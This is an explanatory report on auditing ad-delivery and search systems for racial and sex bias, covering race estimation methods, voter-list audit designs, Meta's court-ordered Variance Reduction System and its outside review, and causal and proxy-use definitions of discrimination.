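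Hard labels based on location are particularly misleading when the system under test also uses location, as Google does for local searches. Weighted estimates can work well there, but only if the auditor's location data is as detailed as the system's. Suppose a job site ranks by block and the auditor knows only ZIP codes. If Black and white residents of the same ZIP code live on different blocks, results will correlate with race within the ZIP code, and even the weighted estimate will be wrong. A feed that also learns from clicks creates the same problem, because tastes can differ by race even among people on the same block.

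Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 in which applicants had stated their race. They used the racial make-up of the census tract as the estimate of each applicant's race. For example, every applicant in one Alabama tract counted as 86 per cent white, 10 per cent Black, 2 per cent Hispanic and 1 per cent Asian or Pacific Islander.

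Hard labels understated approval rates for Black and Hispanic applicants and got the rate for white applicants about right, so they exaggerated both groups' gaps with white applicants. The weighted method understated these gaps because in most tracts white applicants had higher approval rates than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. For Asian applicants, who are less segregated from other groups, the weighted method's error was very small, while hard labels could err in either direction.

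Raising the cut-off from 50 to 90 per cent increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5 to 63 per cent and made the exaggeration worse. The lower cut-off did better only because two opposite errors partly cancelled each other out, which might not happen with other data.

### The range of possible gaps

Since any single estimate may be wrong, Kallus and colleagues calculate every gap compatible with the data. Suppose an area has n applicants, of whom m belong to A, and the lender approves k. The number of approved members of A can't exceed m or k. It also can't be smaller than m + k − n, because at most n − m approvals can go to other people.

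Under its fourth policy, the lender approves 70 people in the richer area and 30 in the poorer one. Members of A could have received up to 30 of the approvals in each area, or none. A's approval rate is therefore between 0 and 60 per cent, and the rate for everyone else falls from 100 to 40 per cent as A's rises. An auditor who sees only these totals can't tell whether A is 100 points behind, 20 points ahead, or somewhere in between. A larger sample would not help, because it still wouldn't link each person's race to that person's result.

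Under the first policy, by contrast, the range shrinks to the true gap of 40 points. Everyone in the richer area gets a loan and nobody in the poorer one does, so it doesn't matter which residents belong to A. In general, the range is narrow if the available features predict either race or the outcome almost perfectly.

Kallus and colleagues applied the method to 14,903 mortgage applications, using the applicant's county, income or both to estimate race. All the ranges it produced for the racial gap contained the true value, but they were wide and included zero, so the data could not show whether any gap existed. Adding income to county barely narrowed them. The public data contained no surnames, so the researchers could not test BISG.

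The ranges are more useful with better information. In a second test, on 4,891 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, Kallus and colleagues used genetic variants related to both race and the right dose. The variants were enough to show that, among patients who needed a high dose, a dosing formula recommended one less often for Asian patients than for others. Platforms don't normally have comparably informative data about their users.

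Bias is especially hard to measure when outcomes are rare. If an ad reaches 1 per cent of the people in each part of the invented city, 1,000 people see it. The location data is consistent with all of them belonging to A, or none of them.

### Taking race from voter records

Outside auditors of ads can avoid estimating race by uploading lists of voters whose self-reported race is public, as Sapiezynski and colleagues did to test Facebook's Special Ad Audiences. Facebook's reports on who saw an ad omit race but include viewers' media markets, which are groups of counties that receive the same television stations.

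In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) combined voter lists with these location reports. They uploaded 400,000 white voters from the Raleigh and Wilmington markets in North Carolina and 400,000 Black voters from other markets, including Charlotte and Greensboro. If Facebook reported that someone in Raleigh had seen the ad, that person was almost certainly one of the white voters. A second audience reversed this, with Black voters from the Raleigh and Wilmington markets and white voters from the others.

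The swap is necessary because people in Raleigh may use Facebook more than people in Charlotte, or cost less to reach. This would look like a preference for white users in the first audience and for Black users in the second. A real racial preference would favor the same racial group in both.

This design also uses location as a proxy for race, but the auditor creates the relation between the two by choosing whom to upload, and can reverse it. This avoids the main problem with hard labels, where race and location are related because of where people live, so the auditor can't separate their effects.

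Auditors also run two ads at the same time, target them at the same audience, and compare who sees each one. If 60 per cent of the people who see each ad are Black, this may be because more Black users were online or because other advertisers outbid the auditor for white users. Those factors would affect both ads, so they don't explain why one ad's viewers would be 60 per cent Black and the other's 50 per cent. Auditors have used such pairs to show that Facebook's own delivery system can skew who sees an ad.

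In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) used this design with audiences of 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters. They also tried using whole states instead of media markets, pairing Black voters from Florida with white voters from North Carolina and then the reverse. Black voters made up about 52 per cent of the people who saw one college's ad in the first pairing and 70 per cent in the second. An auditor who ran only one ad to one audience could have reported either figure. The researchers suspect the gap arose because Facebook use differs between the states, but only Meta has the data to check.

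When voter records don't include race, auditors may have to estimate it before they upload the lists. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) shows that ignoring errors in these estimates can make an audit miss a real skew. Suppose an ad reaches 20 per cent of Black users and 30 per cent of white users, but 15 per cent of the people on the "Black" list are white and 10 per cent of those on the "white" list are Black. The ad will reach 21.5 per cent of the first list and 29 per cent of the second. The measured gap is 7.5 points instead of 10, and may be too small to distinguish from chance.

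The paper proposes adjusting for the expected error to make the test more sensitive. In this example, the auditor could divide the measured gap by 0.85 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.75. This simple correction works only if the people on the wrong list are typical of their real group. They were not typical in the mortgage data, so errors in race exaggerated the gap instead of shrinking it.

### Who drops out of the audit

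Each step of the voter-list design loses people. In Ali and colleagues' tests, about 10 per cent of the ads went to people outside the chosen markets, perhaps because they were travelling or had moved, and the researchers could not infer these people's race. The audiences also contained only registered voters who had described themselves as Black or white, so the results do not cover Asian users, for example.

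A platform may also fail to match many of the names on a list to accounts, and the share it misses can differ by group. For *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana, Shen and colleagues uploaded equal numbers of Black and white voters, but Meta's figures implied that white voters held 57 per cent of the matched accounts. The ads reached an audience that was 58 per cent white. Without checking the match, the researchers might have mistaken that imbalance for bias in delivery.

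The losses were larger on LinkedIn, which did not report the sex of the people who saw an ad. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) therefore used location as a proxy for sex. They uploaded the names of men from half of North Carolina's counties and women from the other half, then swapped the halves for some tests. LinkedIn matched only about 12 per cent of the names. To protect privacy, it also hid the county when two or fewer people there had seen the ad, which removed between 31 and 44 per cent of the views in one set of tests.

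One of these ads, for delivery drivers at Domino's, had 806 views. LinkedIn's report placed 241 of them in the men's counties and 233 in the women's, so women made up 49 per cent of the views with a known county. The report did not show the county for the other 332 views, so the true share of women could have been anywhere from 29 to 70 per cent.

The researchers argued that the hidden views probably didn't distort their conclusions, because the sex ratio is similar across North Carolina's counties. But their audience included only men or only women from each county, so it matters more whether the men's and women's counties included similar numbers of thinly populated ones. Comparing the paired ads is safer, since hidden counties should affect both ads in much the same way. LinkedIn hid 41 per cent of the views for the Domino's ad and 44 per cent for the rival ad, from the grocery delivery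 service Instacart.

LinkedIn's rules did not fully protect privacy either. LinkedIn refused to estimate the size of any audience below 300 people, but Imana and colleagues got around this by requesting the sizes of two larger audiences and subtracting one from the other. They recommend replacing such rules with differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures so that nobody can tell whether any one person is in the data. Auditors can allow for this noise in their calculations if they know how much was added.

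The voter-list method works only where a platform accepts uploaded lists and reports locations. It can't measure differences in ordinary search results or in the unpaid posts in a feed.

### How Meta estimates race

Meta can link every ad to the account that saw it, so it doesn't need media markets, but it still has to estimate race. The system it built under its 2022 settlement with the Justice Department to reduce differences in ad delivery uses users' stated sex and a BISG estimate of race from surname and ZIP code. According to Imana, Shen and colleagues, Meta converts the estimates into hard labels with a 50 per cent cut-off and sorts users into African American, Hispanic, white and other.

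Meta's outside compliance reviewer acknowledged that the cut-off may affect the results, but considered it reasonable because it is common practice. Chen and colleagues' findings give reason for doubt. Location can influence both the ads people see and the race Meta assigns them, which could exaggerate racial differences in the ads people see. If ads also depend on behaviour that differs by race among neighbours, measurements that use Meta's labels could understate those differences. The two errors might cancel out, but nobody can check this without knowing some users' actual race.

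Meta protects the estimates with differential privacy, adding noise to its counts of how often each group has seen an ad and to the figures it gives the reviewer. Noise matters most for small groups, because an error of 10 views changes a count of 50 by 20 per cent but a count of 5,000 by only 0.2 per cent. Meta has not disclosed the amount of noise, even to the reviewer, so an outsider who finds a discrepancy can't tell whether noise explains it.

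Imana, Shen and colleagues question whether the noise is necessary. Meta says it wants to prevent anyone from linking an estimate to a person, but the BISG formula is public, so anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can make the same estimate. The reviewer also receives only totals for each ad. Still, a leak could reveal which ads particular people had seen, which an outsider could not work out from a surname. The stronger criticism is that Meta hasn't explained which threat the noise is meant to counter or how much it reduces accuracy.

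### Whether to ask people for their race

Asking people their race avoids the need to estimate it. American law lets lenders record the race of mortgage applicants, so researchers can calculate the racial gap in approvals directly and test how well estimates work. For car loans, regulators had to rely on BISG estimates, and critics could attack the method instead of the finding.

Lenders are not allowed to ask applicants their race on most other loans, because a lender who knows it can use it to discriminate. The data could also leak, and a government or a later owner of the company might use it for something else. People who have experienced discrimination have the most reason to refuse to answer, and if they do refuse, the data will under-represent the people the audit is meant to protect.

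These objections also apply, in part, to estimates. A company that runs BISG on its users has a record of their probable race, which they neither provided nor had a chance to correct. Self-reported race is more accurate, and therefore more dangerous if misused, but the person has at least agreed to give it.

Chen and colleagues note that American rules let lenders ask applicants to volunteer their race, on the understanding that the answer will be used only to check compliance and won't affect the decision. A platform could do the same with a random sample of its users and keep the answers away from the teams that build its ranking. With answers from 1,000 Black and 1,000 white users, it could measure a gap between two rates near 50 per cent to within about 4.4 percentage points, however closely race and location are related.

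That precision depends on nearly everyone in the sample answering, or on those who refuse being similar to those who answer. A sample of this size would also be too small for most individual ads. If an ad reaches one user in a thousand, only about two people in the sample will see it, so the platform would have to combine data from many ads or ask far more people.

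## Skewed ad delivery and Meta's attempt to correct it

An ad can reach mostly men or mostly white people even if the advertiser asked for a mixed audience. The advertiser sets the targeting, which determines who may see the ad. The platform then chooses which of those people do see it, a step researchers call delivery. It chooses by predicting who will respond to the ad's content, so a user's race or sex can affect which job or housing ads the user sees.

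### The auction

Each time a user of Facebook or Instagram is due to see an ad, their owner, Meta, holds an auction among all the ads that target this user. As Imana and colleagues describe it, the ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. The quality score rates the ad's pictures and text. Most advertisers set only a budget and let Meta bid for them, so Meta's software controls all three terms.

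Suppose an ad for a warehouse job has a bid of $5 and a quality score of 0.02, and Meta predicts that men will click on it 2 per cent of the time and women 1 per cent. The ad's total value is 5 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.12 for a man and 5 × 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.07 for a woman. If the best rival ad has a total value of 0.10 for everyone, every man sees the job ad and no woman does. In practice, rival ads vary in value. If their values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.20, the job ad wins 60 per cent of the auctions for men and 35 per cent of those for women, and men get 63 per cent of its impressions (single displays of an ad to one person).

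The prediction doesn't require data on anyone's sex, because past clicks can reveal it. The prediction may also be accurate, since men may click on such ads more often, but the women who would have clicked still miss the ad.

Competition from other advertisers can also skew delivery. Suppose the estimated action rate is 2 per cent for everyone, so the job ad's value is 0.12 for both sexes. Cosmetics firms compete for women, so the best rival ad has a value of 0.15 for women but 0.10 for men. Only men then see the job ad, although the employer did not distinguish between the sexes and Meta predicted the same action rate for both.

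### Same audience, different ads

In 2019, Ali and colleagues showed that both of these things happen on Facebook. They first ran an ad with neutral content at different daily budgets. Men made up more than 55 per cent of the people who saw it at the lowest budgets, and less than 45 per cent at the highest. This is consistent with women costing more to reach, because a small budget would then go mostly on men.

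To isolate the effect of content, the researchers ran different ads at the same time with the same budget and targeting, so that competing bids would affect all the ads equally. Some bodybuilding ads reached audiences that were over 80 per cent male, and some cosmetics ads reached audiences that were over 90 per cent female. The researchers used the media-market design to infer race, and found that hip-hop ads could reach an audience that was over 85 per cent Black and country music ads one that was over 80 per cent white.

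Users' reactions might have caused these differences, for instance if men had clicked on the bodybuilding ads and Facebook had then shown them to more men. To test this, Ali and colleagues made some of the pictures almost fully transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still read the image. Delivery was skewed in much the same way, so Facebook must have been classifying the pictures automatically and using the result to decide who saw the ads.

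The researchers then ran ads for real jobs, all with identical targeting. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white for lumber job ads, 85 per cent female for supermarket cashier ads, and 75 per cent Black for taxi driver ads. The racial make-up of the audience also varied between housing ads.

### Two jobs with the same requirements

If more men than women have worked in forestry, the lumber ads may have gone mostly to men because more men were qualified for the job. In 2021, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann designed a test that rules out this explanation by pairing ads for two jobs that required the same qualifications but were at companies whose existing workforces differed by sex.

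One pair of ads was for delivery drivers. Most drivers for Domino's, a pizza chain, were men, while more than half of the drivers for Instacart, a grocery service, were women. Anyone qualified to deliver pizza is also qualified to deliver groceries, so if a platform shows the Domino's ad to more men than the Instacart ad, qualifications can't explain it. The other pairs were for software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and for sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller.

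The researchers found differences on Facebook that followed the make-up of the existing workforces, but did not find them on LinkedIn. This suggests that a platform can deliver job ads without this skew, though the LinkedIn result is less certain because LinkedIn hid the county for many of the views.

The design controls for qualifications but not for interest. Women may have been more likely to click on the grocery ad than on the pizza ad, and Facebook may have predicted this correctly. But that is a weak justification for skewed delivery of job ads, because people tend to click on ads for jobs that others like them already do, and a system that learns from those clicks will help keep workforces as they are.

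In 2024, the same three researchers applied the method to education. They paired for-profit college ads with public university ads. For-profit colleges have historically enrolled many Black students, and Meta showed their ads to a larger share of Black users. The difference was wider when the ads used pictures like those in the colleges' own marketing, so an advertiser's choice of pictures and the platform's predictions can reinforce each other. By then Meta had begun to correct delivery for housing, job and credit ads, but not for education ads.

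### The settlement's definition of a fair audience

The correction began with a housing case. The US housing department filed a complaint in August 2018 about both the targeting and the delivery of housing ads on Facebook, and the Justice Department took the case to court in June 2022. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), filed with the lawsuit, Meta denied any wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054 and build a Variance Reduction System. The penalty was the highest then available under the Fair Housing Act, according to the department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*

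The system compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it. The agreement calls the second group the eligible audience. It consists of everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Each person counts in proportion to the number of ads they saw in that time. A group's eligible ratio is therefore

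impressions of all ads shown to the group's eligible members / impressions of all ads shown to the eligible audience.

Suppose an ad targets 500 men and 500 women, and in the past month each man saw 200 ads and each woman saw 300. The women's eligible ratio is 150,000 / 250,000 = 0.6, so the reference distribution is 60 per cent women, even though women are half of the targeted audience.

This weighting makes some sense because people who spend more time on Facebook have more chances to see any ad. But the reference also depends on how many ads Meta chose to show each person. Ebadolahi (2025) argues in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that a fairness target should not depend on past delivery at all.

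A group's delivery ratio is its share of the impressions of the ad in question. The variance, which is not the statistical quantity of the same name, is half the sum of the gaps between the two ratios:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|.

Meta calculates this separately for sex, which it takes from users' profiles, and for race, which it estimates with BISG. The table shows a worked example for race with invented numbers.

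| Group | Eligible ratio | Delivery ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Hispanic | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| White | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Other | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 0.24, and the variance is half of that, or 12 per cent. This is the smallest share of the ad's impressions that would have to move between groups for the two distributions to match. Here Meta would have to move 12 per cent of the impressions to white users, taking 10 percentage points from African American users and 2 from Hispanic users.

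The formula is lenient when a group is small. If African Americans make up 8 per cent of the eligible audience and none of them see the ad, the variance can be as low as 8 per cent, within the looser of the settlement's two limits, 10 per cent. Measuring race and sex separately can also hide a skew. If the eligible audience is split equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and the ad goes only to Black men and white women, in equal numbers, half the impressions go to each race and half to each sex. Both variances are then zero, although no Black woman has seen the ad.

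### Changing the bids

When an advertiser labels an ad as housing, the system waits until enough people have seen it and then starts to measure the variance. It repeats the measurement as the ad runs. To move the variance towards zero, it multiplies the advertiser's bid by a number that can differ from one auction to the next:

total value = multiplier × bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

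In the warehouse example, the ad was worth 0.12 for a man and 0.07 for a woman. A multiplier of 2 would raise the value for women to 2 × 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.12. Or a multiplier of 0.5 would lower the value for men to 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.07. Either change would give men and women the same chance of seeing the ad.

The part of the system that chooses whether to raise or lower a bid doesn't receive the user's sex or race. According to Imana and colleagues, it receives the latest measurement of the variance and an embedding that summarises the user, and has learned from past data which adjustment is likely to help. So the correction probably relies on the same leakage that can cause the skew, because the system could not work out whose bids to raise if the embedding contained no information about sex.

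Meta doesn't tell advertisers what it bid for each user, how it adjusted the bids or how much the adjustment cost them.

In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023), then Meta's vice president of civil rights, announced the launch for American housing ads in January 2023. In October, Austin added that Meta had extended the system to American job and credit ads and would soon use it for housing and job ads in Canada. The settlement did not require these extensions.

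### The targets and the reviewer's figures

The settlement sets targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads with a variance at or below 5 or 10 per cent, so not every ad has to have a low variance. A letter to the court from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) gives targets that rose in three steps, in April, August and December 2023. Ads with fewer than 300 impressions don't count.

Meta reports its coverage every four months, and an outside reviewer checks the report. Meta proposed and pays the reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, and the Justice Department consented to it. The next table covers housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions, which make up the vast majority. The earliest results come from Guidehouse's first report, those for late 2023 from its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (March 2024), and the latest from the October 2024 edition.

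| Variance | Target, April 2023 | Result | Target from December 2023 | Result, Sept–Dec 2023 | Result, May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

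Meta met every target, and its results improved over time. But in the summer of 2024, the variance by estimated race was above 10 per cent for about one in seven of these ads and above 5 per cent for almost a third.

Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's to the decimal, but Guidehouse applied the same formula to Meta's totals for each ad. If Meta had miscounted the impressions, both results would be wrong in the same way. Imana and colleagues point out that the reviewer has no access to Meta's internal data, runs no ads of its own and receives no information about costs.

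One of Guidehouse's tests of Meta's methods on artificial data gives some indication of how much the race figures depend on BISG. When Guidehouse raised the cut-off for assigning a race from Meta's 50 per cent to 60, coverage at the 10 per cent limit rose from 78.5 to 80.8 per cent for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, and coverage at the 5 per cent limit hardly changed. For the larger set of ads with at least 300 impressions, coverage at the 5 per cent limit fell from 54.1 to 52.2 per cent. The two larger shifts, of about two percentage points each, are as large as some of Meta's margins in late 2023, though the comparison isn't exact because Meta's calculation also included noise to protect privacy.

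The March report also disclosed a fault in how Meta estimated the eligible audience. Meta draws a sample of up to 6,000 users for each ad each day. In data from late 2023, about one in ten samples contained fewer than three quarters of the users requested. Guidehouse estimated how much this could have inflated coverage and concluded that Meta would have met its targets anyway. By the summer of 2024, more than 99.9 per cent of ads had samples of at least the expected size on every day they ran.

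### An independent test

Imana and colleagues ran the first test that didn't depend on Meta's figures. They needed pairs of identical ads in which the system acted on only one. They couldn't use real housing ads, because Meta requires advertisers to label those and may reject any without the label. Meta doesn't seem to reject other ads that carry the label, so the researchers used ads for other things and labelled one copy of each as housing.

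They chose six ads. One was for a hair product associated with Black women, and one was for golf, which they expected to go mostly to white men. Of the other four, two were for universities, one was for insurance and one was for a financial product. They ran each ad with and without the label on three audiences, once to measure race and once to measure sex, for a total of 36 pairs. Each audience contained 30,000 people from North Carolina's voter records, split equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Each ad had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours.

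Two copies of the same ad would have competed for the same users, so the researchers showed them to separate samples of voters. Rival advertisers may have valued one sample more than the other. Repeating each experiment on three audiences reduces this risk but does not remove it.

In all 18 pairs measured by race, the variance was above 10 per cent without the system and below 10 per cent with it. In 15 of them it fell below 5 per cent. The variance by sex was already below 5 per cent in 15 of 18 pairs without the system.

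The researchers had to estimate the eligible ratios because only Meta has the data. They used the average delivery ratios of the ads the system had acted on, 42 per cent Black and 58 per cent white. This is partly circular, since ads will tend to lie close to their own average. However, Black voters held about 43 per cent of the matched accounts. That figure doesn't come from ad delivery, so it supports the estimate and suggests that the drop in racial variance is real.

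When Meta's system acted on ads, they reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12 per cent. Most of that increase follows from the fall in reach, since spending the same budget on 9.8 per cent fewer people raises the cost per person by about 11 per cent.

The researchers also tested whether the system treats job and credit ads in the same way as housing ads, using the hair-product ad with different labels. Black users' share of its impressions was

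- 60 to 65 per cent without a label
- 55 to 60 per cent with an employment or credit label
- 43 to 44 per cent with a housing label.

With the estimated baseline of 42 per cent, the employment and credit versions had a variance of roughly 13 to 18 per cent, while the housing version was within 2 points of the baseline. Meta has no legal duty to meet the housing targets for other ads and may have set looser targets for them. This result comes from one ad tested on three audiences, and the ad was for neither a job nor a loan. It shows that the labels can have different effects, but not how far real job ads are skewed.

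### What the targets allow

The settlement counts only impressions, so the independent test also measured reach, the number of different people who see an ad. Imana and colleagues give an extreme example in which an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Each sex gets half the impressions, so the variance is zero if the eligible audience is also half men and half women. Yet 99 per cent of the people who saw the ad were men. Repetition has some value because people often ignore an ad the first time, but showing it repeatedly to one woman doesn't help the women who never see it.

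The coverage targets also give every ad the same weight. An ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million, so Meta could meet the targets while leaving its largest campaigns uncorrected. To estimate the possible effect, the researchers used public data on nearly 33,000 American political ads from 2024, which had 1.3 billion impressions in total. For estimated race, the target allows 19 per cent of ads to exceed the 10 per cent limit. The largest 19 per cent of the political ads had 79 per cent of all impressions.

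Housing ads may be less concentrated than political ones, and there is no evidence that Meta exempts large campaigns. In the reviewer's figures for the summer of 2024, coverage for race was slightly higher among ads with more than 1,000 impressions (85.5 per cent) than among all ads with at least 300 (83.8 per cent). If Meta neglected everything but the smallest ads, coverage would be lower among the larger ones. But these figures don't show how Meta treats campaigns with millions of impressions, and neither do the test ads, which had about 1,500 impressions each. The researchers recommend setting separate targets for small and large campaigns, which would close the gap.

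The most serious objection concerns "levelling down", making two groups equal by giving the better-off group less. In the warehouse example, the ad won 60 per cent of auctions for men and 35 per cent for women. The table compares the two ways of equalising these rates, assuming 100 auctions for each group and the same rivals.

| Change | Impressions, men | Impressions, women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
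| None | 60 | 35 | 95 |
| Double the bids for women | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Halve the bids for men | 35 | 35 | 70 |

Either halving the men's bids or doubling the women's bids brings the variance to zero, but only the second helps any women. It also makes the ad more expensive, so an advertiser with a fixed budget would run out of money sooner, and the total might not rise in practice.

The independent test found signs of levelling down. Six of the pairs used the hair-product ad, which normally goes mostly to Black users and women. In four of these pairs, both groups being compared saw less of the ad when the system acted on it. In a fifth, one group lost a good deal of exposure and the other gained little or nothing. Six pairs with one ad are a small sample, but the fall in average reach across all 36 pairs is also consistent with levelling down. The researchers suggest requiring that the system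 not reduce an ad's total impressions and that Meta bear part of the cost.

Levelling down can help some housing applicants. If 50 people compete for one flat, showing the ad to fewer white users improves the odds for Black users who see it. But if there are more flats than interested readers, levelling down hurts the people who miss the ad without helping anyone else.

### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues compared Meta's system with a much simpler method. They split the $20 budget for one campaign into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Within each campaign, Meta's normal delivery system chose who saw the ad.

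They again ran 36 comparisons with the same six ads. In the vast majority, splitting the budget reached more Black users, more white users, more men and more women than a single campaign under Meta's system for the same total of $20, so it cost less per person. This is probably because the normal delivery system can look for the people in each group who are cheapest to reach and most interested, and nothing forces it to bid more than the budget requires.

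Equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences, because one group may cost more to reach than another. The researchers present the method as evidence that an audience can be made fairer without making it smaller, not as a finished solution.

Most advertisers couldn't split their budgets by race and sex themselves, because they don't know the race of the people they target, and Meta bars housing advertisers in the United States from targeting by sex. Meta could split budgets for them using the race estimates it already makes, but it would have to sort individual users into campaigns by race and sex. According to the settlement, Meta proposed to use these data only for aggregate measurements, with protections against identifying individuals. Budget-splitting would be harder to reconcile with that proposal than the current system is, though it would be easier for an outsider to understand.

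### Other ads and other countries

Users have less protection from skewed delivery of ads outside housing, employment and credit. Meta planned to cover insurance and other financial products from early 2025, but not education. In February 2025, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in Washington, D.C., alleging that it steers ads for for-profit colleges towards Black users and ads for public colleges towards white users, the pattern that the 2024 study had reported. The Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising* (2025) reports that the court refused to dismiss the case in July 2025. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

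In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Facebook had reinforced stereotypes by showing job ads for "typically female professions" mainly to women, and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm (Dotto, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). In October 2025, France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, found that Facebook's system for showing job ads treated users differently because of their sex (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). The watchdog gave Meta three months to describe how it would make job ads non-discriminatory.

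Meta rejected the French finding. NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options". When Meta launched the Variance Reduction System, Austin wrote that approaches to fairness in advertising were still evolving but that Meta could not wait for consensus. That is a reasonable defence of starting with an imperfect system, but it doesn't address the later finding that a simpler method reached more people for the same money.

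### The end of court oversight

The settlement was due to expire on 27 June 2026, four years after the court approved it. Meta's duties to run the system for housing ads, meet the coverage targets and pay for an outside reviewer would then end unless a court or a new agreement extended them. The government's promise not to sue Meta again over the same allegations also lasted only for the term of the settlement.

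Neither Meta nor the U.S. Department of Justice appears to have announced since then that the system has been extended, replaced or ended. The department's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by the reviewer, the latest from October 2024 and revised that December. The settlement called for a report every four months, so the reviewer should have written several more before the term ended. Without them, the public record of how well the system worked stops at August 2024, almost two years before Meta's obligation to run it was due to end.

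## When relying on location counts as discrimination

Meta's settlement treated every gap between an ad's viewers and its eligible audience as something to reduce, regardless of cause. That standard would make little sense for a restaurant search. Someone looking for dinner needs places nearby, so in a segregated city Black and white users will see different restaurants, and few people would call this discrimination. If a job site hides well-paid jobs from one district, Black and white users will also see different jobs, and many people would object. The two gaps may be equally large, so we can't distinguish the cases by measuring the gaps.

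### The causal test

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, judge such cases by how the protected attribute influences the result. They draw a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects. For a restaurant search, one chain of arrows runs from race to home neighbourhood, then to the distance to each restaurant, and then to the ranking.

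Someone then has to decide which variables are "resolving", meaning that we accept the attribute's influence on them as non-discriminatory. A ranking shows unresolved discrimination if any chain of influence leads from the attribute to the ranking without passing through a resolving variable.

The standard example is admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which once accepted a smaller share of women than of men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and their acceptance rate, adjusted for department, was slightly higher than men's. If choice of department is a resolving variable, the lower overall rate is not discrimination.

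The restaurant search passes if distance is a resolving variable and location affects the ranking only through distance. It fails if the search engine also learns that people in one district rarely click on expensive restaurants and hides these from everyone there, because location then affects the ranking through something other than distance. The job site fails too, unless a justified variable such as commuting time explains why it hides the jobs. Commuting time can't justify hiding a remote job.

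Kilbertus and colleagues also describe a more permissive version, which allows every chain except those that pass through a variable labelled as a proxy. If P is the proxy and R the prediction, the requirement is

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′.

Here "do" means setting the proxy from outside, as if an experimenter moved people into or out of a district at random. The distribution of predictions must not change as a result.

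Deleting the proxy from the inputs may not achieve this. Suppose a job site scores applicants by how many interviews employers have offered them, and employers offer two fewer interviews to each applicant from the segregated neighbourhood of the invented city because they dislike the address. The offers still reflect the address after the site deletes it. To cancel the effect, the site must add two to the score of everyone who lives there, which requires knowing their address.

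It is harder to work out that two is the right number of offers to add. Suppose members of group A also get 1.6 fewer offers wherever they live. A's share of the population is 62.5 percentage points higher inside the neighbourhood than outside, so residents get on average 2 + 1.6 × 0.625 = 3 fewer offers than other people. Adding three would overcorrect. Adding two satisfies the permissive version but leaves A's other disadvantage of 1.6 offers, which the address does not cause. Under the stricter version, that disadvantage would still be discrimination unless a resolving variable explained it.

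The test therefore depends on a correct causal graph, which data alone may not supply. Kilbertus and colleagues show this with an example from earlier work by Hardt, Price and Srebro, in which two hypothetical scenarios produce identical data, so no statistic can tell them apart. In one, the best predictor relies only on a resolving variable. In the other, the same predictions depend directly on the protected attribute. Even people who agree on the graph may disagree about how to label its variables. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) calls these labels "deliberate judgment calls". If Berkeley's departments had discouraged women from applying, calling department choice a resolving variable would have hidden the discrimination.

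### The proxy-use test

A different test starts from the program itself and requires no causal graph of society. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, break a model into its intermediate steps and check whether any step is both associated with the protected attribute and influential on the decision. If X is the result of a step and Z the attribute,

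association = 1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z).

H(Z | X) is the uncertainty about the attribute that remains once X is known, H(X | Z) is the reverse, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The result is 0 if X and the attribute are unrelated and 1 if each reveals the other completely. Influence is the chance that the decision changes when the step's result for one random person replaces its result for another.

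Suppose the job site's program checks whether a user lives in the segregated neighbourhood and, if so, hides a job. The association between this check and membership of A is 0.14. The check's influence is 0.32, the probability that one of two random residents lives in the neighbourhood and the other doesn't (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). A restaurant search that made the same check to list local restaurants would have the same association and influence.

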